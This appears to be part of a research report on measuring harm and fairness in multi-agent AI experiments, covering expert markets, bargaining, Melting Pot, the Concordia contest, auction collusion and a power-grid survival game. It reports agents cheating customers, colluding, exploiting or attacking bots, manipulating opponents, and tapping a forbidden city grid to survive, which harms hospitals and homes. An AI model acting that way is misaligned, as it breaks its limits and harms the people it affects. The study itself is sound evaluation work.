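Differences within the groups could change some of these figures. In the self-interested market with reputation, only about 30% of the experts had a customer in any given round. If one expert had won all the business in every round, the Gini coefficient would be 0.65 instead of 0.15 and the minimum would be 0. But however the consumers divided their 55 units, at least one received less than the 25.6 it could have had by staying out.

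### Measuring the shortfall

If agent *i* has the payoff *x*ᵢ and the baseline *b*ᵢ, its shortfall is

*s*ᵢ = max(0, *b*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)

For a group, the same formula applies to the sums of its members' payoffs and baselines. The consumers in the reputation market have a group shortfall of 102 − 55 = 47, and the efficiency-loving experts have one of 0 − (−60) = 60. Of the measures in the table, only the shortfall calculated separately for each group shows both losses.

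A group's total shortfall can still hide the shortfall of an individual member. The consumers who faced self-interested experts without reputation averaged 40 each, well above their outside option, but one of them could have ended with 10 while the others averaged 50. The members' individual shortfalls add up to at least the group's shortfall, and to more if some members end up above their outside option and others below it. A researcher who has every agent's payoff should therefore compute the individual shortfalls first and then add them up by role.

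Subtracting the outside option from the total instead of from each side's payoff defeats the purpose. The efficiency score that Erlei and Meub report works like this. It takes the market's income per round, subtracts what the agents would earn without trade, and divides by the largest possible gain. Honest treatment produces an average surplus of 6 per consumer, so the maximum income is 24 a round, while no trade gives 6.4. For the market with reputation, the score is

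(9.75 − 6.4) / (24 − 6.4) = 0.19

The experts gained 100 while the consumers lost 47, so the score is positive, though low, which suggests that trade did some good.

In the efficiency-loving market the losers, here the experts, are easier to help. The combined payoff of an expert and its customer doesn't depend on the price, so an expert that cares only about this sum has no reason to cover its costs. Honest treatment costs the expert 4 on average, but consumers paid about 3.4. If consumers had paid one unit more for each of the 64 treatments per market and had kept buying, the experts would have ended with a gain of about 4 and the consumers with about 341, leaving the total at 345.

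Experts given a different goal produced nearly the same total without a shortfall on either side. Erlei and Meub told these "inequity-averse" experts to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer. With reputation, the experts earned about 59 over 16 rounds and their customers about 283, roughly 343 in total. Without reputation, the experts ended slightly below zero.

### Separating cheating from luck

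The consumers' results also depend on how often they happened to have a small problem, which the cheap treatment solves. According to Erlei and Meub, consumers facing self-interested experts were significantly worse off when reputation was possible (55, against 160 without it). That would be a surprising effect of reputation, and judging by the published averages, luck may account for much of the difference.

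In both conditions the experts under-treated essentially every big problem, so a consumer who bought a treatment benefited only if the problem was small. Under the rules, half of all problems are small. The average prices, purchase rates and consumer payoffs imply that small problems made up about 69% of treated problems without reputation and about 48% with it.

A gap this large is very unlikely if each consumer's problem in each market was a separate random draw. Perhaps all 15 markets in a condition used the same sequence of problems, so a lucky sequence would not average out. At the intended rate of one half, consumers would have expected about 67 with reputation and 79 without it. Both are below 102, so consumers could expect to do worse by trading than by staying out in both conditions, although the data show a shortfall in only one.

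An outside option is usually certain and a trade is often a gamble, so an agent can end up worse off than its outside option after a sensible decision, or better off after a foolish one. A researcher who knows the odds can remove this luck by comparing the outside option with the trade's expected payoff. Otherwise, the researcher needs many runs with independent draws.

### Choosing the baseline

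The outside option is a natural baseline for a market because it shows whether an agent would have done better by refusing to trade, but the comparison depends on what the researcher lets agents do instead. Erlei and Meub compared their results with an experiment on human participants by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in which the experts also received 1.6 for staying out. Without reputation or other safeguards, average income per round was 14.3 in the human markets and 14.6 in those of GPT-5.1 agents with no stated goal. The efficiency scores, however, are 0.13 for the humans and 0.47 for the language models, mainly because the human groups would have earned 12.8 a round without trading, compared with 6.4 for the language models.

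For comparison with GPT-5.1, human consumers in the same experiment earned 1.21 a round without reputation and 0.94 with it, so they too would have done better by staying out of the market.

In other sandboxes the outside option is worth little or doesn't exist. SovSim, the commons game with a boss or a king, gives agents no way to leave. If leaving were worth zero, no subordinate would ever have a shortfall, even when a king emptied the pool. Moderate exploitation in markets may also produce no shortfall when the outside option is low. For example, sellers who collude can raise prices a lot before buyers would be better off without the product.

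Symmetric play is a better baseline for measuring the effect of power. GPT-5 workers with a boss each get about 15 less than agents in SovSim's symmetric game. A researcher could also use a reference policy, a fixed rule for how agents ought to or could be expected to play. If that rule has the boss take no more than each worker does, the workers' shortfall rises to about 58 each.

Using the same model on both sides gives a neutral baseline only if the agents also have the same role. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models bargain over how many units a buyer should order and how much it should pay. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. When the same model played both sides, the buyer's share of the gains ranged from 38% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

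The choice between these two kinds of self-play as a baseline can reverse a conclusion about whether a seller did well. When Qwen3-Max sold to a GPT-5.2 buyer, it kept 34% of the gains. This is 25 percentage points more than a Qwen3-Max seller keeps against a copy of itself, but 28 points less than the 62% a GPT-5.2 seller keeps against a copy of itself.

Economic theory can supply the reference policy. In another of Erlei and Meub's conditions, "verifiability", experts had to charge for the treatment they gave. Theory predicts that competing experts will then charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. An expert earns 1 from either, so it has no reason to cheat, and consumers can work this out from the prices. Over 16 rounds, the consumers should earn 320 and the experts 64. In the markets with self-interested experts and no reputation, the consumers earned only about 123.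 That was slightly more than they would have earned outside the market, so their shortfall from the outside option is zero, but it was less than 40% of what theory predicts.

However, a share of the gains can meet the theoretical prediction and still seem unfair. Liang and Xu told each agent how quickly a deal would lose value for each side during the talks. When the deal loses value much faster for the buyer than for the seller, theory gives the buyer about 13% of the gains, because the buyer loses more by waiting. The language-model buyers got about 40%. A buyer that got 20% would still be above the theoretical baseline, though few people would call that division fair.

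The outside option is the right baseline for finding out whether participation hurt an agent. To measure the effect of a special role, researchers need a version of the game without that role. Reference policies are most useful for estimating how much an agent could have gained under better play. Researchers should choose both the baseline and the welfare measure before they see the results.

### Bargaining between unequal models

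A weaker negotiator can lose money while the total gain stays the same. If a buyer values a product at 100 and it costs the seller 60, a sale produces a gain of 40 at any price. A price of 80 gives each side 20, and a price of 95 gives the buyer 5 and the seller 35.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models, all since superseded, negotiate the prices of real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both sides saw the retail price, the seller also knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. To measure the effect of using a weaker model, they took negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline, then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or a small model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

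Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' figure as a drop in what they earned, but the percentages refer to the sale price. The effect on profit is larger: if a seller's costs are 80% of the baseline price, a 14% price cut removes about 70% of the profit. The average payment in the sample was around $1.4 million, so expensive homes dominate these figures, and the loss on a phone could be quite different.

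The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer against a GPT-3.5 seller moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved it by up to 14.9 points.

Some agents accepted deals that were worse than no deal. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. For o4-mini, the rates were 3.0% and 0.3%. These rates partly reflect a deliberately difficult test in which some buyers had a budget of only 80% of the wholesale cost. In those cases no price could satisfy both sides, so the correct response was to refuse the deal.

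A buyer can stay within its budget and still do worse than its outside option. When buyers could spend up to 120% of the retail price, every model stayed within its budget, but several sometimes paid more than the retail price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the buyer revealed its budget and the seller raised its offer to match. A buyer with a $1,200 budget that pays $1,100 for a $1,000 product is within its budget, but it has a shortfall of $100 if it could have bought the same product elsewhere at the retail price.

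Newer models can also achieve high total gains while leaving one side worse off. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, nine models each bargained with a copy of themselves, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. They captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before deducting for delay. Yet 6.5% of the agreements left one side with an expected loss, even though the agents had instructions to reject such contracts. With the weakest model from each of three companies, one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest.

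Those bad contracts hardly affected total gains. The models missed 4.6% of the possible gains, and loss-making contracts accounted for only about 0.6 percentage points of that. The other side gained most of what the losing side lost. Nearly all of the loss-making contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study that do not reason step by step before answering. Both are among the oldest in the study, so their age could be part of the explanation.

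Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The mixed pairs captured 96.8% of the possible gains, statistically indistinguishable from the 96.1% of matched pairs. But this measure leaves out how the gains were split, which depended on which side had the better model. A GPT-5.2 seller made an average profit of $931 from a GPT-5-mini buyer, while a GPT-5-mini seller made only $680 from a GPT-5.2 buyer.

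People may not notice such losses either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. In two of the four parallel versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Participants still rated the deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7.

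Haiku sold one broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. The owner may have preferred $38 to keeping the bicycle, and if so was no worse off than outside the market. But the owner got $27 less with Haiku than with Opus, the stronger agent. The participants' satisfaction may not be typical, because they were self-selected colleagues, but the study gives some reason not to rely on complaints as evidence of harm.

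### Efficient deals that favour one side

When two sides negotiate over more than price, they can increase their total gain as well as divide it. In AgenticPay, the benchmark introduced in *From Chats to Markets*, buyers and sellers also negotiate terms such as delivery speed, return policies and lease length. Suppose faster delivery is worth $10 to the buyer and costs the seller $4. Agreeing to it adds $6 to their joint gain, and the price determines how they split it. The agents don't know each other's preferences, so they have to discover such opportunities in conversation.

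AgenticPay counts a deal as efficient if it achieves at least about 95% of the largest possible joint gain. An efficient deal also counts as fair if the two sides' shares of that maximum multiply to at least 0.20. This is a lenient standard, since it allows one side to take up to about 72% when the full gain is realised. Even so, no more than 8.9% of any model's agreements were both efficient and fair.

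| Model | Efficient agreements | Efficient and fair | Efficient agreements that were also fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.2% | 8.5% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.5% | 8.1% | 56% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found efficient deals more often than any other model, but about 60% of them were too lopsided to count as fair. GPT-5.4 found fewer efficient deals but almost as many that were both efficient and fair. A benchmark that rewarded only the joint gain would give Claude credit for all its efficient deals, including those in which one side received nearly everything.

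Most agreements were inefficient. On average the models left between 33% and 43% of the possible gain unrealised, so in many deals the side that did worse could have received more without the other side getting less. Trying to help that side can therefore go together with trying to raise the total, at least until deals become efficient.

Averaging the results for buyers and sellers separately hides most of this lopsidedness. The published scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 imply that sellers received only about 0.05 more than buyers on average, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible joint gain. But within each task, the side that did better received about 0.18 more than the other. Sometimes the buyer did much better and sometimes the seller did, so most of the differences cancelled out. To find these losses, a researcher has to compare the two sides within each deal before averaging.

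## Scoring the agents under test and the others separately

In a market, researchers can compare buyers with sellers. To find out how a new agent affects the agents around it, they can instead divide the group into a focal population of agents under test and a background population whose behaviour they fixed in advance. If the new agent does well, the average scores of the two populations help to show whether it created gains or took them from others.

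The method comes from Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind built for agents that learn by trial and error. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the tests with more than 80 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded them to more than 250.

### How Melting Pot sets up a test

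Each test starts with a substrate, which is the map, objects and rules of a game without its players. One substrate is an orchard where a patch of apples never grows back once agents have picked it bare, and another is a version of rock-paper-scissors. Since the 2022 version, players in the same substrate can have different roles. In Daycare, for example, a parent can pick fruit from both trees and shrubs, while a child can reach only the shrubs.

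Researchers can train the focal population on the substrate for as long as they like, but the focal agents don't meet the background population until the test. Melting Pot trains the background agents, which it calls bots, to behave in particular ways. Some always cooperate, some never do, and some cooperate until another player fails to cooperate.

Each scenario fills some of the places in the game with focal agents and the rest with bots. The focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. Leibo and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car manufacturer to explain why both modes are needed. The manufacturer can't know in advance whether its cars will be rare or will make up most of the traffic, and a car that drives well among human drivers might cause jams when most other cars behave the same way. For this reason they also included a "universalization"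 mode, with no bots, in which copies of a single agent take every place.

The score is the focal per-capita return. "Return" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for the total reward an agent collects, which is its payoff. With *m* focal agents and *k* background agents, the two averages are

*F* = (sum of the focal agents' payoffs) / *m*

*B* = (sum of the background agents' payoffs) / *k*

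and the group's total is *W* = *mF* + *kB*.

### Why the focal return is the primary score

Leibo and colleagues wanted one clear measure to compare training methods across very different games, and Agapiou and colleagues point out that the total doesn't work because it is always zero in a zero-sum game. Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2023), in *marl-jax*, a software package for such experiments, give an example from the rock-paper-scissors substrate. When the agents from each of two training methods played among themselves, both groups averaged exactly 0.00. Against Melting Pot's bots, the focal return separated the two methods, although the total would still be zero. One group averaged between 3.79 and 13.52 depending on the scenario, and the other between −7.10 and 11.52.

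A total would also mix the focal agents' results with the bots'. In one scenario of a fruit-trading game, a single focal farmer joins an economy of 11 bots, so its earnings would be a small part of the group's total.

Agents that learn to maximise the group's return do not necessarily score well on this measure. Agapiou and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the mean return of everyone in their training group. On average these agents did worse in the tests than self-interested ones, but in the river-cleaning game Clean Up they were the only ones that did significantly better than agents that acted at random.

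Leibo and colleagues proposed two secondary measures to supplement focal return when judging whether agents are suitable for practical use. Both come from the same tests. The first is the background per-capita return, which could reveal side effects that hurt the wider population but spare the focal agents. Harm to the bots may indicate how the agents would affect people. The second is the inequality of the bots' individual returns, which shows whether they share any benefit or harm fairly.

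### Five focal agents and three background agents

Suppose five focal agents share a resource with three background agents. A researcher first runs the game with a set of reference focal agents, and everyone gets 10. The researcher then replaces the focal agents with new ones and keeps everything else the same:

| | Reference focal agents | New focal agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal return | 10 | 14 | +40% |
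| Background return | 10 | 4 | −60% |
| Total welfare | 80 | 82 | +2.5% |
| Minimum welfare | 10 | 4 | −60% |
| Equality score | 1 | 0.77 | −23% |

The total rises because the five focal agents gain 4 each, or 20 in all, while the three background agents lose 6 each, or 18 in all. The minimum and the equality score both get worse, but neither shows which population lost. Both measures would be the same if three focal agents had received 4 each and five background agents had received 14 each.

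The size of each population determines whether the total reveals the harm. In visitor mode, with three focal and five background agents, the same individual changes would add 12 from the focal agents and subtract 30 from the background agents. The total would fall from 80 to 62, making the problem obvious. In resident mode, there are more focal agents, so their gains count for more in the total.

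The GPT-5 boss game in SovSim has a similar pattern if we treat the boss as the focal agent, the workers as the background and the symmetric game as the reference.

A researcher who ran only the new agents would know that the background agents got 4 but not whether the new agents had hurt them. The bots may be poor players, or their designers may have trained them to give away much of what they collect. The same result of 4 can therefore support three different conclusions:

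| Background return with the reference agents | Effect of the new focal agents on each background agent |
|---|---|
| 10 | A loss of 6 |
| 4 | None |
| 2 | A gain of 2 |

The gap between the two populations in a single run doesn't show whether the new agents helped or hurt the background agents. That requires comparing the background agents' scores with the new agents to their scores with the reference agents. If the background agents scored 2 with the reference agents and 4 with the new ones, the new agents helped them, even though the new agents finished 10 ahead.

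To attribute a change to the new agents, the researcher has to keep the substrate, roles, bots and population sizes the same, and repeat both versions often enough to rule out chance. The measured change also depends on which reference agents serve as the baseline. They could be an earlier version of the agents under test, more copies of the bots, or agents that do nothing.

Melting Pot already includes runs that could serve as references. Agapiou and colleagues also tested agents that act at random and "exploiters", self-interested agents trained directly on the test scenario, to put focal returns from different games on a common scale. Researchers could record the bots' returns in the same runs. But random agents are not always the worst partners. In one cooking scenario, they scored higher than all the trained agents because they stayed out of the skilled bots' way, while the trained agents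 interfered with the bots.

### Externality Mushrooms

One Melting Pot substrate, Externality Mushrooms, makes the effect of each choice on other players unusually easy to calculate. Five players collect mushrooms, and the colour determines who receives the reward:

| Mushroom | Reward to the eater | Reward to each other player | Total | Steps needed to digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
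| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 10 |

A player can't move while digesting. Eating an orange mushroom lowers the eater's score by 0.1 and may destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom of any colour can make red ones grow back, but green ones grow back only after somebody eats green or blue, and blue ones only after somebody eats blue. If everyone eats only red ones, the mushrooms eventually run out.

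In one scenario a single focal agent visits four bots that prefer green. According to Agapiou and colleagues, a successful visitor eats red mushrooms whenever it can, and so exploits the cooperative bots. Suppose each bot eats 20 green mushrooms. The visitor can also eat 20 green ones, or it can eat 40 red ones in the same time because it doesn't have to stop and digest them:

| | Visitor eats 20 green | Visitor eats 40 red |
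|---|---|---|
| Focal return | 40 | 72 |
| Background return | 40 | 32 |
| Total welfare | 200 | 200 |

The visitor gains 80%, each bot loses 20% and the total stays the same. If the visitor ate 60 red mushrooms, the total would rise to 220 but the bots would still get 32 each. This example assumes the bots eat as much as before. In the real game they could lose more, because fewer green mushrooms grow back when the visitor stops eating them.

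The focal return includes the benefits that focal agents provide for each other. With three focal agents in the group, a green mushroom gives them a total of 1.2, more than the 1 they get from a red one. Red is the better choice for them only because they can eat it faster. The focal return excludes the other 0.8 from a green mushroom, which goes to the two bots.

Mehta and colleagues tested one set of trained agents in all four scenarios of this substrate:

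| Scenario | Score of the agents under test |
|---|---|
| One focal agent with four cooperative bots | 547.70 |
| One focal agent with four selfish bots | 13.21 |
| Three focal agents with two cooperative bots | 293.02 |
| Three focal agents with two selfish bots | 38.04 |

The agents scored 91.56 when they played among themselves. Agents with the same training scored about 41 times higher with four cooperative partners than with four selfish ones, so a researcher comparing training methods has to use the same bots for each one.

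Mehta and colleagues don't report the bots' returns, so readers can't tell from the published scores whether these agents cooperate or exploit. If the 547.70 came from everyone eating green, each cooperative bot also received about 548. If it came from the focal agent eating mostly red, the bots received much less.

### Losses that two averages miss

Separate averages still hide differences within each population, as well as harm to anyone whose payoff the simulation doesn't record. In the eight-agent example, the focal return would be 14 even if four agents got 17 and the fifth got 2, and the background return would be 4 even if two bots got 6 and the third got nothing.

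Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an orchard substrate where the apples grow in rooms that a single agent can defend. Agents learn to occupy a room, keep everyone else out and harvest its apples sustainably. They could in principle produce just as much with less inequality by taking turns, but this would not raise the focal return, which depends only on how much the focal agents collect in total. The researchers have never seen agents learn to take turns there without help.

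Measuring inequality among the bots would reveal the case in which one of the three gets nothing, which has a Gini coefficient of 0.33. But it would not detect an equal loss for all three, so it is useful only alongside the background return.

Bots may also be too rigid to respond as real partners would. In the substrate Gift Refinements, players collect tokens, and a token can turn into three when one player gives it to another. Some scenarios include bots that keep giving tokens even if they get nothing back. With these bots, a focal agent can do well by accepting gifts and returning nothing, but a person would probably soon stop giving. The test then overstates how much an agent would gain by exploiting people. It could overstate or understate the harm to them, because a person who stops giving loses fewer tokens to the exploiter but also loses the chance to gain from exchanging gifts.

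Other bots respond to what players do. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, some cooperate until another player has defected a set number of times (one to three), then defect in every later encounter. These bots are harder to exploit, but they still follow a simple rule that a focal agent can learn.

In a zero-sum game, the background return adds no information beyond the focal return, because *mF* + *kB* = 0 and so *B* = −(*m*/*k*)*F*. If four focal agents average 6 against four bots in rock-paper-scissors, the bots must average −6. That loss is the result of a fair contest rather than a side effect of the focal agents' behavior.

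The same payoffs would mean something different in a shared orchard. If each focal agent gained 6 and each bot lost 6, the focal agents may have taken the bots' apples. A researcher has to decide from the rules of the game whether a loss for the background population counts as harm.

### How contest entrants treated the bots

In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report on a 2023 contest that counted only the focal return and attracted more than 600 participants. In the final phase, they tested entries from 23 teams on 51 new scenarios, and eight teams beat the best existing baseline.

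Trivedi and colleagues defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, and measured welfare as the sum of all players' returns. But they ranked the teams by focal return alone. To connect this score to welfare, they chose scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. An agent could still get a high score without promoting welfare if it found a way to raise its own return by harming the bots.

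Several teams designed their agents to tell focal players from bots. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how one of the top six teams did this in a game about claiming territory. Its agents began each run by turning and firing a beam in a fixed pattern. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a bot, and tried to take its territory and shoot it. Another leading team wanted its agents to cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma but to cooperate less with bots or defect against them.

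In Clean Up, some focal agents took advantage of the bots' willingness to reciprocate. They lined up at particular places on the map to recognise each other, and one of them started cleaning the river. This prompted the bots to clean too, and the focal agents then switched to eating apples and left the cleaning to the bots.

The organisers did measure the effect on the bots. In the appendix, they plot the focal and background returns of the top 12 teams for each of the contest's four games, and they conclude that the comparison supports using measures besides the mean focal return. These plots put the 2021 proposal into practice, although the background returns did not affect the ranking.

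### The Concordia contest

Researchers now use the same method for language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that used Concordia, a simulator in which agents describe in words what they want to do. A program called the Game Master, which also uses a language model, decides what happens next and tells the agents what they observe.

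In the contest's five substrates, agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to strike for higher wages, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played small games such as the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show. Contestants wrote the software around the language model, including the agent's memory and the questions it asked itself before acting. They all used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which is small and now long out of date. Twenty-five teams submitted final entries, which the organisers tested in resident and visitor modes on 14 new scenarios.

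The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Smith and colleagues describe the scoring in two ways. In their general protocol, the score is the proportion of all agents in the scenario, including bots, that play jointly cooperative strategies. In their account of the contest, a language model scored each agent on the scenario's outcome, and the ranking depended on average returns. Under the second system, an agent could do well by exploiting a cooperative bot, without increasing cooperation. Smith and colleagues also report that the official ranking closely matched the agents'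 average focal scores.

They justify using individual returns by saying that the scenarios reward an agent only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain. If that were always true, a high focal return would itself be evidence that the others had benefited. But they also say the test scenarios contained several opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. In the haggling game, for instance, once two merchants have agreed to trade, a better price for one is worse for the other.

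The Game Master also scored the other players, but Smith and colleagues don't publish these background returns, which could show how often entrants gained at their partners' expense. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, one aim was to find out which agent designs lead to more cooperation. The returns of an agent's partners would be useful evidence for this.

The descriptions of the entries are another reason to look at those returns. One team designed its agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by repeating and altering what they had said. Two others, Sherlock and Secret AIgent, tried to recognise copies of themselves, like some of the 2023 entries. This didn't help them much, since they came 23rd and 20th of 26 in the main ranking, below the rational agent in 16th. That ranking used Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses between pairs.

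The choice of background population also affected which entries did well. MegaMind, an entry that chose among several personalities to counter its opponents, came first in the main ranking. The best entries then played against each other, with the rational agent included for comparison, and MegaMind came last of the six by Elo rating. Three voting methods placed it fourth, so its exact position is uncertain, but its success against the organisers' bots didn't carry over to games against the other leading entries.

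The winner of that final round had been fourth in the main ranking. Its designers had told it to look for common ground with other agents without forgetting its own expected profit. Every finalist was also a partner for the others, so the organisers could calculate how well each finalist's partners did. Comparing the winner with the rational agent on this measure would show whether the winner's partners also benefited from its search for common ground.

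## Harm to people and agents outside the score

The background agents in a mixed group have recorded payoffs, so a researcher can measure how the agents under test affected them. But many people whom agents could affect have no recorded payoff. If a town drank from the river in GovSim's pollution scenario, no formula applied to the factory owners' payoffs could show the town's loss, because those payoffs don't depend on whether anyone drinks the water.

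A researcher needs more data, not a better index, to detect the town's loss. One option is to keep a payoff account for the affected party, which records what it gains and loses, even if no language model plays that party. This can show how much the party lost, but somebody has to choose the units. The other option is to log harmful events separately, such as each time an agent cuts off somebody's power. Logging doesn't require choosing units, but it doesn't show how bad each event was.

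### Adding a town to GovSim's river

In GovSim's pollution scenario, all five agents own factories, and each pallet of widgets they produce pollutes 1% of the river. Piatti and colleagues define an agent's reward as the amount of the shared resource it collects, so nobody downstream has a payoff. The software tracks the share of clean water, but a river that is 94% polluted still counts as surviving.

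The same data would be enough to give a town an account. Suppose that a pallet is worth 1 to the factory owner who makes it. The town draws its water after the month's production and before the river recovers, and it loses 0.5 for each percentage point of pollution. Here are three possible runs of twelve months, in which all the owners produce equal amounts:

| | 10 pallets per owner each month | 5 pallets per owner each month | 20 pallets per owner in month one, then collapse |
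|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' total | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Efficiency | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| Equality score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean water when the town draws it | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| Town's account | −300 | −150 | −600 |
| Owners and town together | 300 | 150 | −500 |

The first run gets perfect scores on GovSim's measures, although the town receives half-polluted water every month. The second run halves the town's loss, but its efficiency score is only 50%. That score penalises groups in the fishery for leaving fish they could safely have caught, but in the river it penalises them for leaving clean water, which the town needs.

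The owners and the town both do worst when the river collapses, so the existing measures already give some warning of that harm. But they don't show the conflict between the owners and the town over how much to produce when the river survives. With the town's account, a researcher can compare how the town fares in the two runs where the river survives, much as the background return shows how the other agents in a mixed group fared.

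### Buyers facing sellers who collude

Sometimes the missing party has a payoff, but the researchers leave it out of their results. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied sellers acting together, unlike the experts, who cheated their customers individually. Five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. A lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each agent could trade one lot per round. The software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and if a bid covered the asking price, the lot sold at the midpoint between the two.

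Every trade creates a surplus of $20. At a price of *p*, the seller's profit is *p* − 80 and the buyer's surplus is 100 − *p*. Agrawal and colleagues report the average price and the sellers' total profit, but not the buyers' surplus or the number of trades. Dividing the sellers' profit by the average profit per lot gives a rough number of trades, from which the last three columns below follow:

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' profit | Lots traded (estimate) | Buyers' surplus (estimate) | Total surplus (estimate) |
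|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers cannot send messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 | $977 | $1,590 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 | $406 | $857 |
| Messages, with a regulator reading them | $86.24 | $365 | 58 | $804 | $1,169 |
| Messages, with pressure to keep margins high | $96.26 | $378 | 23 | $87 | $465 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 | 28 | $107 | $557 |

Sellers' profit differs by less than a dollar between the second and last rows, but buyers' surplus fell by about three quarters, from $406 to $107. Looking only at sellers' profit would therefore hide the combined effect of the pressure and the regulator. The sellers earned more on each lot but sold fewer lots, which left their profit almost unchanged, and both changes reduced the buyers' surplus.

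Communication between sellers seems to have hurt both buyers and sellers. Sellers made less profit when they could exchange messages, although the 95% intervals overlap (381 to 521 with messages, 385 to 919 without). Agrawal and colleagues conclude that buyers can end up paying inflated prices without sellers earning more. The estimates of buyers' surplus are less certain than the published profits, because they combine averages over sessions that may have had very different prices and numbers of trades. The sellers in the table all ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

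In these auctions the total surplus also fell when prices rose, because high asking prices prevented trades that would have benefited both sides. A price rise that prevented no trades would not change the total. If the 43 lots in the second row had all sold at $96.16, the sellers would have earned about $692 and the buyers about $164, and the total would still be $857. A researcher who reports only the sum of the buyers' surplus and the sellers' profit would therefore hide the buyers' loss, even if the data include the buyers.

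A comparison with the outside option wouldn't reveal the harm either, since a buyer who doesn't trade gets nothing. Agrawal and colleagues use $90 as the competitive price, halfway between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' valuation of $100, but with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, any price in that range would match supply with demand. The claim that $96 is too high therefore depends partly on how one thinks the two sides should divide the surplus. The fall in the number of trades is a loss regardless of how the surplus should be divided.

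### Agents that survive at people's expense

Event counts are useful when the affected people have no role in the simulation's economy. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four agents running on the same language model in a 13-turn game. Each agent loses one unit of power per turn and shuts down permanently when it runs out. Agents can draw on a small shared battery or tap a city power grid for 10 units at a time, but their instructions state that using the grid is forbidden and directly harms people by taking power from hospitals and homes.

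Under scarcity, each agent starts with 10 units and needs about 12.5 to survive. The battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each takes 2.5. In the medium condition, each agent starts with 15 units and could survive without taking anything. Mohammadi and Yavari ran eleven models, all since superseded, ten times in each condition. Five of them show the range of results. "Taps" are the average number of times per run that the group used the city grid:

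| Model | Survival, scarcity | Taps, scarcity | Survival, medium | Taps, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 36.0 | 100% | 34.3 |
| o4-mini | 100% | 34.2 | 100% | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 8.4 | 100% | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.5% | 5.4 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45% | 0.1 | 100% | 0.9 |

Of the eleven models, Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for the highest survival rate under scarcity but did the most harm to people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did the least harm, ranked second from last in survival. In the medium condition, every agent of every model survived, so the survival rate doesn't distinguish the models, even though their average number of taps ranged from 0.7 to 34.3.

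Mohammadi and Yavari write that the most exploitative models failed to reach the goal of survival, but in their own results, all three of the models they name had a 100% survival rate under scarcity. Their claim suggests that harming people was also bad for the agents, which those survival rates don't support.

Most of this harm was also unnecessary. Four taps, one per agent, would have kept everyone alive even without the battery. The Gemini groups took about 360 units from the grid, though they needed only 10 more than they started with. In another version of the game, the software told agents that they felt guilty after tapping the grid and satisfied after cooperating. Gemini's taps under scarcity then fell from 36.0 to 8.2, and all the agents still survived. A researcher who recorded only survival would have missed that improvement.

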